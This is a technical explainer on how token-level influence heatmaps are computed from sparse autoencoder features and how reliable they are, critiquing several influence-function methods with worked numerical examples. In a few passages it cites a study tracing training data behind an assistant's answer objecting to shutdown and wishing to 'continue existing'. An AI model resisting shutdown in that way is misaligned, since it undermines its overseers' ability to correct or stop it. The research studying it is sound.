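# Token-level influence heatmaps from sparse autoencoder features: how they are made and how far they can be trusted

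## Background: influence scores, sparse autoencoders and the question a heatmap answers

A token-level influence heatmap colours some of the words in a text from a language model's training data. The coloured words are meant to be the ones that helped produce a particular answer from the model. A token is the unit of text a language model handles, either a word or a piece of one. The heatmaps discussed here combine two tools. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how much one training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active parts out of thousands.

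Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) give a typical case in *Correcting Influence*. They fine-tuned small language models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in elementary science, and picked a question that a model got right only after fine-tuning: why does the Earth's rotation make the constellation Orion appear to change position? The fine-tuning example that their method ranked as most influential was a question about when the rotating Earth makes stars seem to cross the sky. In the heatmap of that example, the colour is concentrated on "Earth rotating", "on its axis", "causes stars", "appear", "move" and "sky". How the colours were calculated determines whether a reader can conclude from the heatmap that the model learned about apparent motion from this example, and from these words in it.

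### Input attribution and training-data attribution

Most coloured text in language-model research shows input attribution, which estimates which words of the prompt drove an output, taking the model as it is. Training-data attribution estimates which of the model's training examples shaped that output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines both, along with a third kind that scores internal components such as neurons, and treats all three as ways of scoring different things for the same output. Koh and Liang (2017), who brought influence functions into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wrote that other methods explained a prediction in terms of the model, whereas theirs was meant to explain where the model came from. The word "heatmap" still referred to input attribution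 when *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) introduced influence functions as the alternative to token-level heatmaps.

The two kinds of claim need different tests. To check whether "Orion" in the prompt mattered, one can delete the word and run the model again. The model does not see the training sentence when it answers, so directly checking whether the coloured word "axis" mattered would mean changing the training data and retraining. The two claims are easy to confuse because Yu and colleagues colour the test question in the same style as the training example. The colours on the question show where influential features are active, but they do not measure how much the answer depended on those words.

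Earlier work also examined which parts of a training example make it influential. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing children from the training data until only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these children, the four training children had the largest influence scores, each 30 to 40 times as large as the next example's. Differentiating the influence scores with respect to the contents of those four records showed that the entry marking the patient as a child accounted for much of the effect. A heatmap over words is meant to provide the same kind of information for text, which has no labelled columns such as "child".

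### Influence as a derivative

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a loss small; in a question-answering model, the loss on an example is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Suppose that training on $n$ examples has ended at the parameters that minimise the average loss. Now give one training example slightly more weight, by adding $\varepsilon$ times its loss to the average, and let the parameters settle again. The influence of that training example on a test example is the rate at which the test loss changes as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero:

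$$I = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{train}}$$

Here $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example. Each gradient has one number per parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the gradient of that average changes as the parameters change.

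The derivation of the formula starts at the minimum, where the average loss has zero gradient. The extra weight adds $\varepsilon g_{\text{train}}$ to the gradient, and the parameters must shift by an amount $\Delta$ that cancels this term. To first order, $H\Delta = -\varepsilon g_{\text{train}}$, so $\Delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$. The dot product of this shift with $g_{\text{test}}$ gives the change in the test loss.

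For a model with a single parameter, where $g_{\text{test}} = 2$, $g_{\text{train}} = 3$ and $H = 4$, the influence score is $I = -1.5$. Giving the training example an extra weight of 0.01 lowers the test loss by about 0.015. If the example's gradient were $-3$ instead, the score would be $+1.5$ and the extra weight would raise the test loss. Under this formula, then, helpful training examples have negative scores and harmful ones have positive scores.

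Many authors flip the sign. The 2020 paper puts a minus in front so that positive means supportive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it, which also reverses the sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) keeps the formula but measures the answer's log-probability instead of its loss. Log-probability rises as loss falls, so positive again means helpful. *Correcting Influence* is inconsistent about the sign. It uses the formula above, under which helpful examples score below zero, yet its text associates positive scores with better agreement between training and test gradients, and it presents a summed influence of $+44.27$ for the star question as support for the Orion answer. Under that formula, the number belongs to an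 example that makes the answer worse. Presumably a minus sign was dropped somewhere between the equations and the figures, but a reader cannot tell from a colour alone whether a word helped or hurt.

### The Hessian and damping

The inverse Hessian matters because, as Koh and Liang describe it, it measures the "resistance" of the other training points. If an example pushes the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the loss on the rest of the data, the parameters move only a little. If the direction barely affects that loss, they move further, and the example has more influence. With $H = 0.5$ in place of 4, the score above becomes $-12$. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out in a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image came out as helpful and every other image as harmful. The full formula found many harmful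 images among those with the same label.

Nobody can compute the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ exactly for a language model. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, and inverting it is far harder than storing it. Practical methods therefore replace $H^{-1}$ with a curvature approximation that is easier to compute.

Inverting $H$ is difficult even apart from its size. Along certain directions in parameter space, the eigenvectors, $H$ multiplies by a single number, the curvature in that direction, and inverting $H$ means dividing by it. In a large network, many of these numbers are near zero, and some are negative because training did not end at a true minimum. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature before dividing. A direction with curvature 0.0001 would magnify a gradient 10,000 times, but with $\lambda = 0.001$, the value Yu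 and colleagues use, it magnifies it about 900 times. Damping also makes slightly negative curvatures positive. Grosse and colleagues also replace $H$ with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvatures. Each of these choices changes how much the flattest directions contribute to the score.

### A local estimate

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains influence as how the trained model would change if a copy of a training example were added to the dataset. Retraining the model for every candidate example would measure this directly, but it would take too much compute. The influence formula instead estimates the change by calculating how quickly the finished model would shift as the example's weight in training increased, then extrapolating in a straight line.

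Removing a training example amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the linear approximation predicts a change in test loss of $-I/n$. Koh and Liang compared this prediction with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits, and correlated at 0.86 for a small convolutional network that had not finished converging. The second result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and the retraining started from the already trained ones.

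Language models are a harder case. Sindlinger and colleagues list the assumptions that these networks usually violate, including that training reaches a true minimum and that curvature is positive everywhere. They add that the result of retraining without an example varies with the randomness of the run. According to Grosse and colleagues, influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. They instead approximate how the model responds when it fits the extra example while a penalty keeps its outputs and parameters close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss larger events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence to study grammar, therefore interprets its scores as responses to extra weight on an example, not as predictions of retraining. Yu and colleagues give the same caution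 about their own scores.

Computing influence scores more accurately would not close this gap completely. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to re-optimise almost exactly. Removing examples and giving them extra weight still ranked the training data differently, because the two methods measure different effects, and the rankings diverged further as the size of the extra weight changed. Scores also apply only to one saved state of the model, or checkpoint. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does not compare them across checkpoints because each describes a small disturbance around a different point. Even a perfectly computed influence score would therefore not show that the model would have failed the Orion question without the sentence about moving stars.

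### Hidden states and positions

So far, each training example has one gradient and one score. For models trained to predict the next token, researchers can split the loss, and with it the influence, into one term per token. Yu and colleagues instead use the model's hidden states to calculate influence per token.

A transformer, the architecture behind the language models discussed here, turns a text of $T$ tokens into $T$ vectors and revises them layer by layer. The vector at position $t$ after a given layer is called the hidden state at that position. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. In text-generating models, the causal mask lets position $t$ draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the input.

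In "the Earth rotating on its axis", the hidden state at "Earth" is therefore the same whatever words follow. The hidden state at "axis" can hold information about the Earth and rotation as well as axes, and the heatmap's colour on "axis" refers to that whole hidden state.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes in one hidden state $x$, rewrites it as a longer list of numbers $r$ that are mostly zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

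$$r = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, r + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder, which consists of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$, computes a raw score for every feature (every coordinate of $r$). The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is subtracted before encoding. The function $\sigma$ then determines which features stay active. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest, while TopK keeps the $k$ largest. With raw scores of 2.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, ReLU keeps three features and TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first and the last. The resulting value for each feature is its activation, meaning how strongly it fires at that position. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one fixed direction per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus $b_{\text{pre}}$.

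*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies TopK and then ReLU, which sets any negative scores among the $k$ largest to zero. Its method, MOSAIC, extends the approach to models that take in images as well as text. In one of the paper's models, the SAE turns each hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 8,192 features, of which at most 128 can fire at any position. The SAE handles each position separately, using the same encoder and decoder.

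Researchers train an SAE by adjusting it to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, while leaving the language model unchanged. Some error always remains. Both methods insert the SAE into the running model, so the later layers receive $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and the heatmaps explain this altered model, not the original. The effect on the model can be slight or severe. When Yao and colleagues put an SAE at layer 19 of a Gemma model, accuracy on questions about images fell from 59.1 to 58.7 per cent, but at layer 12 it fell to 33.2 per cent.

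A feature need not match any concept a person would name. In the star example, Yu and colleagues describe feature 1338 as firing mainly on "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky", so it seems to represent astronomy. Feature 1835 fires on "Earth", "causes" and "appear", and on the answer options "day" and "daytime". Yu and colleagues interpret it as covering the time frame of the question, but one could as easily call it a mixture.

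### From training example to colour

To make a heatmap, Yu and colleagues first use a comparison of gradients that takes little compute to cut the training set to between 1 and 10 per cent of its size, then rank the remaining examples by their influence on the chosen test question. They divide a highly ranked example's influence among its active features by measuring how the score responds to each activation. They then assign each feature's share to the tokens on which it fires and colour those tokens, with hue showing the dominant feature and intensity showing the size of the score. Yao and colleagues also trace influence from training example to feature to phrase or image region, but they distribute each feature's share across individual positions differently. They also rank examples by the absolute size of their influence, so a top-ranked example may have worked against the answer.

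The influence formula applies directly only at the start of this route. Yu and colleagues say their strongest evidence is at the level of training examples and features, and they call the coloured tokens "derived projections".

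## Splitting influence by token directly from the training loss

Token heatmaps of training data predate SAE-based ones. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues coloured the words of pretraining documents by splitting the influence score directly among tokens, without using features, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues present their method as a correction of this one.

### A sum over tokens

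For a model trained to predict the next token, the loss on a training text $z_1, \dots, z_T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = -\log p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so $g_{\text{train}} = \sum_t g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$. The other two factors in the influence formula do not depend on $t$, which gives

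$$I = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t, \qquad I_t = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_t$$

Whatever curvature approximation stands in for $H^{-1}$, the terms add up exactly to the score computed with that approximation.

Yu and colleagues write the split in this form and credit it to Grosse and colleagues. Most of the 2023 heatmaps, however, divide the same total in another way, by the position where each part of the weight update arises. Grosse and colleagues compute influence only for the weights of the feed-forward layers. Such a layer applies the same weight matrix $W$ at every position, so the gradient for $W$ is a sum over positions:

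$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Here $a_t$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how the loss on the whole text would change if the layer's output at that position changed. The heatmap colours each position by the value of the influence formula with that position's term in place of $g_{\text{train}}$.

The phrase "President George Washington" shows how the two splits differ. The numbers below are invented and leave out the prediction of "President". Each cell holds the influence that one prediction produces at one position.

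| Position of the update | Predicting "George" | Predicting "Washington" | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "President" | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| "George" | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total for the prediction | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The zero appears because the model predicts "George" before it receives "George" as input. A map by position uses the totals on the right and colours "President" and "George", while a map by predicted token uses the totals at the bottom and colours "George" and "Washington". Both maps are exact, and each adds up to −1.5.

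### What the highlighted word stands for

Grosse and colleagues use the same phrase to warn readers about the position map. If the phrase is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the map highlights "President", the token before it, so a reader who does not know about this offset will attribute the influence to the wrong word. In their heatmap for the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the token before "George" is often the highlighted one.

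They also warn that the term for each position depends on the whole sequence, which is harder to correct for because shifting the colours by one token does not help. The term's $a_t$ carries information from earlier tokens, and its $\delta_t$ carries information from later predictions. In their example, if the attention layers gather information about a sentence at its punctuation marks, a full stop could have a large score even though removing it from the text would matter less than removing some other word. They recommend the maps for finding which part of a long text was influential, and report that they learned little from whether a single token was positive or negative.

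They also tried to estimate directly what would happen if training lacked one token. A token serves in training both as a target to predict and as context for later predictions, so they erased each role separately. Erasing a target means dropping its loss term, which gives $I_t$ again. This takes little computation, because they only need to nudge the parameters in the direction of $H^{-1}$ times the gradient of the test answer's log-probability and compare every training token's log-probability before and after. Since influence is symmetric to first order, the training tokens whose log-probability rises most are those whose extra weight would most raise the answer's log-probability.

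Erasing a token from the context was harder. Grosse and colleagues found no satisfactory formulation, so they defined it as setting the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, to zero. In practice they compute the effect of slightly rescaling that vector, which is quite different from deleting the word.

For the prompt "Water is composed of", the three maps highlight different words in a training text that contains the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". The target map gives a high score to "hydrogen", the context map to "water", and the position map to "of", which is where the model has to predict "hydrogen". Because of this offset, the score on "of" can look like noise. For an answer in which an assistant objects to being shut down, the most influential texts include a story about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. In that story, the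 target map highlights "monster" and "anything to drink", while the position map highlights words such as "he" and "well". The target map is easier to read in both cases, but these are two chosen examples, and a map that makes sense to a reader may still be wrong about the model.

### The independence objection

Yu and colleagues object that the split "implicitly assumes that the tokens in each training sample are independent". They call the resulting estimates theoretically unsound because words in a text are strongly correlated.

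Neither the sum nor its individual terms require the tokens to be independent. If two tokens have identical gradients, each receives the same score and the total is still right. The influence formula can be derived for the loss on one token just as for the loss on a whole example, so $I_t$ is the rate at which the test loss changes as training puts more weight on predicting that token in that context.

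The objection does hold against a common reading of the map, which takes $I_t$ to be the effect of the word by itself. When a model trains on the sentence about the rotating Earth, the term for "axis" measures the effect of learning to predict "axis" after "the Earth rotating on its". Replacing "Earth" with "wheel" would change the gradient for "axis", even though the predicted word is the same. "Earth" also affects the prediction of every later word that depends on it, but the term for "Earth" includes none of that effect. In the same remark, Yu and colleagues correctly say that a token's score includes the effects of correlated tokens in its context, which is close to the warning Grosse and colleagues had already attached to their own maps.

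Correlation can also make summed scores a poor predictor of large changes. The scores are first-order estimates, so the predicted effect of dropping two loss terms is the sum of their separate effects. But if a text states a fact twice, dropping only one statement may have little effect even though dropping both has a large one. The same problem arises with duplicate training examples.

The 2023 method does assume that tokens are independent in one place, its curvature approximation. Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC, which describes the curvature of each layer through two much smaller matrices. A layer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a text. The mean square of that sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens, $T$, if the terms are independent and average to zero, but as $T^2$ if they are identical. For a text of 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and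 colleagues estimate the two small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then use gradients summed over whole texts to correct the strength of the curvature along each resulting direction. They note that this can still miss correlations that do not line up with those directions. The remaining error affects the scores of whole examples as well as those of tokens.

Yu and colleagues address this by computing influence for SAE features, which they describe as approximately independent. On OpenBookQA, 98.67 per cent of the SAE feature pairs they compared had an absolute correlation below 0.1, against 64.9 per cent for the text embeddings. Low correlation is a weaker property than independence, and they acknowledge that the features are not strictly independent. They also measured correlation between features, whereas the objection was about words, and an SAE does not remove the context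 from a hidden state.

### When the loss has only one term

Splitting influence by predicted token also requires a loss that is a sum over tokens, as Yu and colleagues point out. They want a method for general prediction tasks, where a training example consists of an input and one label. If training scores only the answer to a multiple-choice question, the words of the question have no loss terms of their own, so the formula cannot assign them any influence.

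The split by position does not have this limit. The feed-forward layers apply the same weights at every position, so the gradient is still a sum over positions, including those in the question. The limit therefore applies to the formula Yu and colleagues cite, but not to the one behind most of the 2023 heatmaps. Neither formula splits influence over features, which needs a different calculation because the gradient is not a sum with one term per feature.

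### Per-token influence without a Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of similar models. Starting from the trained parameters, they take many small, noisy training steps while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards the start. At each step they record the loss on every token of the training and test texts. The influence of training token $s$ on test token $s'$ is the negative covariance of the two losses over the cloud:

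$$\text{BIF}(s, s') = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_s(w),\, \ell_{s'}(w)\big)$$

A covariance can measure influence because giving token $s$ more weight shifts the cloud towards parameters $w$ for which the loss on $s$ is low. If the loss on $s'$ tends to be low for the same parameters, its average falls too. The covariance is then positive and the influence negative, so helpful tokens have negative scores, as in the original influence formula. Because $\ell_s$ is the loss for predicting token $s$, the colour belongs on the predicted token, which removes the one-token offset but not the dependence on context.

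Per-token scores from EK-FAC measure the effect of each training token on the whole test answer. The Bayesian version scores every pair of training and test tokens separately, and summing a training token's scores over the test tokens gives its effect on the whole answer, as in the EK-FAC definition. In the open language model Pythia-2.8B, the strongest pairs include "She" with French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". Kreer and colleagues use correlations for these figures, so a strong colour means that two losses move together, regardless of how far they move.

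They consider the signs of their scores clearly interpretable, whereas Grosse and colleagues reported difficulty interpreting theirs. However, the two methods can disagree on the sign. In an image classifier, photographs of oranges helped the model classify a photograph of a lemon according to the Bayesian score, but hurt according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues hypothesise that both could be true, because oranges may help the model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another.

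There is little evidence so far that the Bayesian scores are more accurate for language models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, and compared the resulting losses with those predicted from influence scores. The average rank correlation was 0.110 for the Bayesian scores, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain product of gradients, with standard deviations above 0.1 for all three. They attribute the weak Bayesian result to the difficulty of sampling model parameters well. The test used scores for whole sequences, so it does not measure the accuracy of the token scores.

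### Shared words in small models

A coloured word may get its score mostly because it appears in both the training text and the query. For the shutdown answer, Grosse and colleagues found that the 20 most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of tokens with the query and were at best vaguely related to it in meaning. The assistant in the query had said it would prefer to "continue existing", and one of the texts was a news article about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, wants the crew to stay.

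Kreer and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap in Pythia-2.8B. They searched 400 training texts for influences on an answer in which an assistant describes its objective function. The texts ranked highest by EK-FAC and by the Bayesian method were not obviously relevant to a human reader. Much of the Bayesian influence came from full stops, from "service" in the training text paired with "services" and "serving" in the answer, and from "myself" paired with "my". The small pool of texts and the size of the model may partly explain these results.

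Yu and colleagues study models with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, a size at which word overlap is a serious alternative explanation. They interpret the heatmap of the star question as evidence of a shared concept rather than isolated word matches. But the test question and the training question both mention the Earth, its axis and the sky, and both use the word "appear". Colour on those words would be expected under either explanation. A training example that described the same motion in different words would better distinguish the two.

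In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) leave out pairs of identical tokens when they average Bayesian scores over groups of tokens, because the covariances of these pairs may be spuriously high. Even without those pairs, the scores partly reflect the role a token plays in the text. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the 30 other tokens with the highest influence on a given token predicted its class better than chance for every class tested, including brackets, line breaks and the endings of words. Two coloured words in a heatmap may therefore be related through spelling or layout rather than subject.

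These relations also change during training. Early on, training on opening delimiters such as brackets helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but soon each made the other worse. To test whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model and, for 500 steps at a time, quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete a pair already seen earlier in the text. In roughly the first 500 steps, the extra weight made the model learn to complete such pairs later or not at all. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it made little difference, and after step 4,000 it sped up the learning. A heatmap computed from the finished model gives each token a single colour, so it cannot show that the same token helped at one stage of training and hurt at another.

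## Computing the influence carried by each feature

Yu and colleagues split influence over SAE features by measuring how a training example's gradient changes as the features switch on. They first fine-tune the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On OpenBookQA, this raised the accuracy of their instruction-tuned Llama model from 42.0 to 72.8 per cent, so the model learned a good deal from the fine-tuning data.

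Yu and colleagues then freeze the model, train SAEs at different layers, and pick the layer in the middle half of the network where inserting the SAE reduces accuracy least. For the Llama model this was layer 11, where accuracy fell to 70.4 per cent. An SAE at layer 13 would have lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but removing the 50 top-ranked features there changed 46 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 65 per cent at layer 11. They therefore consider the deeper features less useful for explaining the model.

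### Splitting the model at the SAE

The SAE divides the model's parameters into a lower set $\theta_1$, which turns the text into the SAE code $r$, and an upper set $\theta_2$, which turns the code into an answer. Yu and colleagues hold $\theta_1$ fixed and treat $r$ as the input to the upper part. The influence formula is the same, except that both gradients and the Hessian are taken with respect to $\theta_2$ only.

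This leaves out the training example's effect on the lower layers. With an SAE at layer 11 of a 16-layer model, the score reflects only changes to the last few layers. If the sentence about moving stars mainly improved how the model's early layers represent motion, the score would not include that improvement, even though the features depend on those layers.

Because $H$ is symmetric, the two gradients are interchangeable in the formula, and either could be split over features. Yu and colleagues split only the training gradient, because influence measures how extra weight on the training example would affect the loss on a fixed test example. Splitting the test gradient would show which features of the test question make its loss sensitive to training. Concept Influence, another 2026 method, is closer to this second approach because it puts the feature on the query side.

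### The gradient as a function of the code

To split the training gradient, Yu and colleagues write it as a function of the code, with the training label $y_{\text{train}}$ held fixed:

$$G(r) = \nabla_{\theta_2}\, \ell(r, y_{\text{train}}; \theta_2)$$

$G(r)$ equals $g_{\text{train}}$ when $r$ is the code that the training example produces. $G(r)$ has one entry per upper parameter, or about 600 million entries in the models Yao and colleagues use.

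The derivative of $G$ with respect to one activation, $\partial G/\partial r_j$, shows how the gradient responds to a small nudge to feature $j$. It does not show how much of the gradient exists because the feature is on at all. For that, Yu and colleagues need a baseline, and they choose the code in which every feature is zero. They then apply integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a change in a function among its inputs. It scales the whole code up from zero, passing through $\alpha r$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

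$$G(r) = G(0) + \sum_j r_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j}(\alpha r)\, d\alpha$$

The equation follows from the chain rule. When $\alpha$ grows by a small amount $d\alpha$, feature $j$ grows by $r_j\, d\alpha$, and $G$ changes by the sum of $r_j\, (\partial G/\partial r_j)\, d\alpha$ over all features. Adding these changes from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact total change if $G$ is smooth. Multiplying each feature's term by $-g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}$ gives its share of the influence score.

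Every feature has an activation at every position in a text, so the sum also runs over positions. Yao and colleagues add up a feature's terms over the sequence to get its feature influence.

### The baseline and the remainder

The term $G(0)$ is the gradient that remains when every feature is off. In that case, the SAE's decoder outputs only its constant offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ at every position, so the upper layers receive the same vector regardless of the input text. They still produce a prediction, and its loss on the training label has a gradient.

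In a multiple-choice task, such a gradient can do little more than shift the upper layers toward one answer letter. If the training and test questions have the same correct letter, this shift alone could lower the test loss. Its contribution, $-g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}G(0)$, is part of the training example's influence, but it is not assigned to any feature, so no word is coloured for it. Yu and colleagues do not report its size. Measuring it would take one more run of the upper layers with the code set to zero.

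Yu and colleagues call zero the natural baseline for a sparse code. This is reasonable, although no real text produces an all-zero code at every position. Researchers sometimes switch off a feature by setting it to its average value instead, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* With a baseline of $m_j$ for feature $j$, the factor $r_j$ in the decomposition becomes $r_j - m_j$. A feature that fires at 2 but averages 3 would have a factor of $-1$ instead of 2, which could reverse the sign of its influence. The choice of baseline matters most for features that fire almost everywhere, since they are rarely zero.

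### The shortcut and what it costs

Evaluating the integral means computing the derivative at many values of $\alpha$. Yu and colleagues compute it once, at the realised code, where the forward pass has already produced the activations they need. Their feature influence is

$$I_j = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\, r_j\, \frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j}(r_{\text{train}})$$

An inactive feature scores zero because $r_j = 0$. Yao and colleagues use the same formula and describe it as a first-order attribution relative to inactive features.

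The shortcut is exact only if the derivative stays the same all the way from zero to the realised code. Take a stand-in with one feature and one parameter, $G(r) = r^2$, and a realised activation of 3. The gradient rises from 0 to 9, so the true change is 9. The derivative at $r = 3$ is 6, so the shortcut gives $3 \times 6 = 18$, twice the true change. Other shapes give other errors:

| $G(r)$ | True change from $r=0$ to $r=3$ | Shortcut at $r=3$ |
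|---|---|---|
| $2r$ | 6 | 6 |
| $r^2$ | 9 | 18 |
| $r/(1+r)$ | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| $-r/(1+e^r)$ | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The last row is a real training gradient, from Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression with a single parameter equal to 1, a single input $r$ and a positive label. As $r$ grows from zero, the gradient first becomes more negative, because the parameter has more effect on the prediction. It then shrinks back towards zero, because the model already gives the right label a high probability. At $r = 3$ that probability is 95 per cent and the gradient is shrinking, so the shortcut gets the sign wrong and would score the only feature of a helpful training example as harmful.

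In this small model, the sign flips once the probability of the right label exceeds about 78 per cent. A language model has many features and parameters, and may not behave the same way. But Yu and colleagues fine-tune for four passes over the data, which presumably leaves the model confident about many of its training answers.

Features that work together cause a different problem. Suppose $G = r_1 r_2$, with activations of 1 and 3, so the gradient is 3 and would be zero if either feature were off. Integrated gradients give each feature 1.5, whereas the shortcut gives each feature 3, for a total of 6. The shortcut's value is the amount the gradient would fall if that feature alone were removed, not the feature's share of the total.

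Scores can also cancel. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs often reconstruct one dominant direction of the hidden state from several features whose other components offset one another. The shortcut scores each feature separately, so these features could get large scores of opposite sign that nearly vanish when summed.

### How well one derivative predicts a real change

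*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used the same kind of estimate to predict how changing the activity passed along connections between a model's components would affect its output, then made the changes to check. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects, and the fitted line suggested that they were too large by a factor of about two. For one connection examined in detail, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The $r^2$ example shows the same pattern as $r$ moves from 3 down to 0.

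Results for SAE features are better. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that the single-derivative estimate was generally quite good, though sometimes too small, and that an approximation based on integrated gradients improved it significantly. Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of models and SAEs on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. To predict a feature's effect, they multiplied its activation by the derivative at each position and summed the products, as Yao and colleagues do. They then set the feature to zero and measured the effect on the answer's log-probability. The predicted sign was right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where the measured effect was not zero. The approximation failed for most features when they instead pushed the model along a feature's direction by five times the feature's highest observed activation.

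These experiments measured changes in the model's output, whereas Yu and colleagues apply the shortcut to a training gradient, which can be nonlinear in ways the output is not. In the logistic regression above, applying the shortcut to the loss gives a change of −0.14 where the true change is −0.64, which is too small but has the right sign. Applying it to the gradient of the same loss gives the wrong sign. The sign agreement that Guo and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut gets the signs of feature influences right.

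Shares from the full integral must add up to the example's influence minus the remainder, so one could test the shortcut by comparing its total with that number. Yu and colleagues do not report this comparison. A large gap would show that the shortcut had failed, but agreement would not prove each share right, since errors can cancel.

### All features from one backward pass

Even with the shortcut, computing $\partial G/\partial r_j$ directly is slow. The usual method is a Jacobian-vector product, which measures how the whole gradient changes when one feature is nudged and requires one pass through the upper model per feature. Storing the results for all features at once would take an estimated 400 GB for the Llama model. Yu and colleagues first avoided this by combining each result with the test gradient as soon as they computed it and then discarding the result, but they still needed a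 pass for every feature.

Their faster method changes the order of the steps. Let $s = H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$. This vector does not depend on the training example's code, so it can move inside the derivative:

$$I_j = -\,r_j\, s^{\top}\frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j} = -\,r_j\, \frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\big(s^{\top}G(r)\big)$$

Define $P(r) = s^{\top}G(r) = g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}G(r)$. Unlike $G$, $P$ is a single number, and one backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to all its inputs. The feature influences are then

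$$\vec{I} = -\,(\nabla_r P) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

Both routes agree in a case with two parameters and two features. Let $G(r) = (r_1 r_2,\ r_1^2)$, $r = (1, 3)$ and $s = (2, -1)$. In the feature-by-feature route, the derivative of $G$ is $(3, 2)$ for the first feature and $(1, 0)$ for the second, and their products with $s$ are 4 and 2. The faster route differentiates $P = 2r_1r_2 - r_1^2$ at the same point and also gives 4 and 2. Multiplying by the activations and adding the minus sign gives feature influences of −4 and −6. They sum to −10, although the example's influence is $-P = -5$. This doubling comes from the shortcut, as it did for $r^2$, and not from the reordering.

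Yu and colleagues justify the reordering with Clairaut's theorem, which states that the order of two partial derivatives does not matter for a sufficiently smooth function. $G$ is already a derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, so each feature influence involves one derivative with respect to parameters and one with respect to activations. We can therefore also interpret a feature's influence as how the training loss's sensitivity to that feature would change if the upper parameters moved in the direction $s$.

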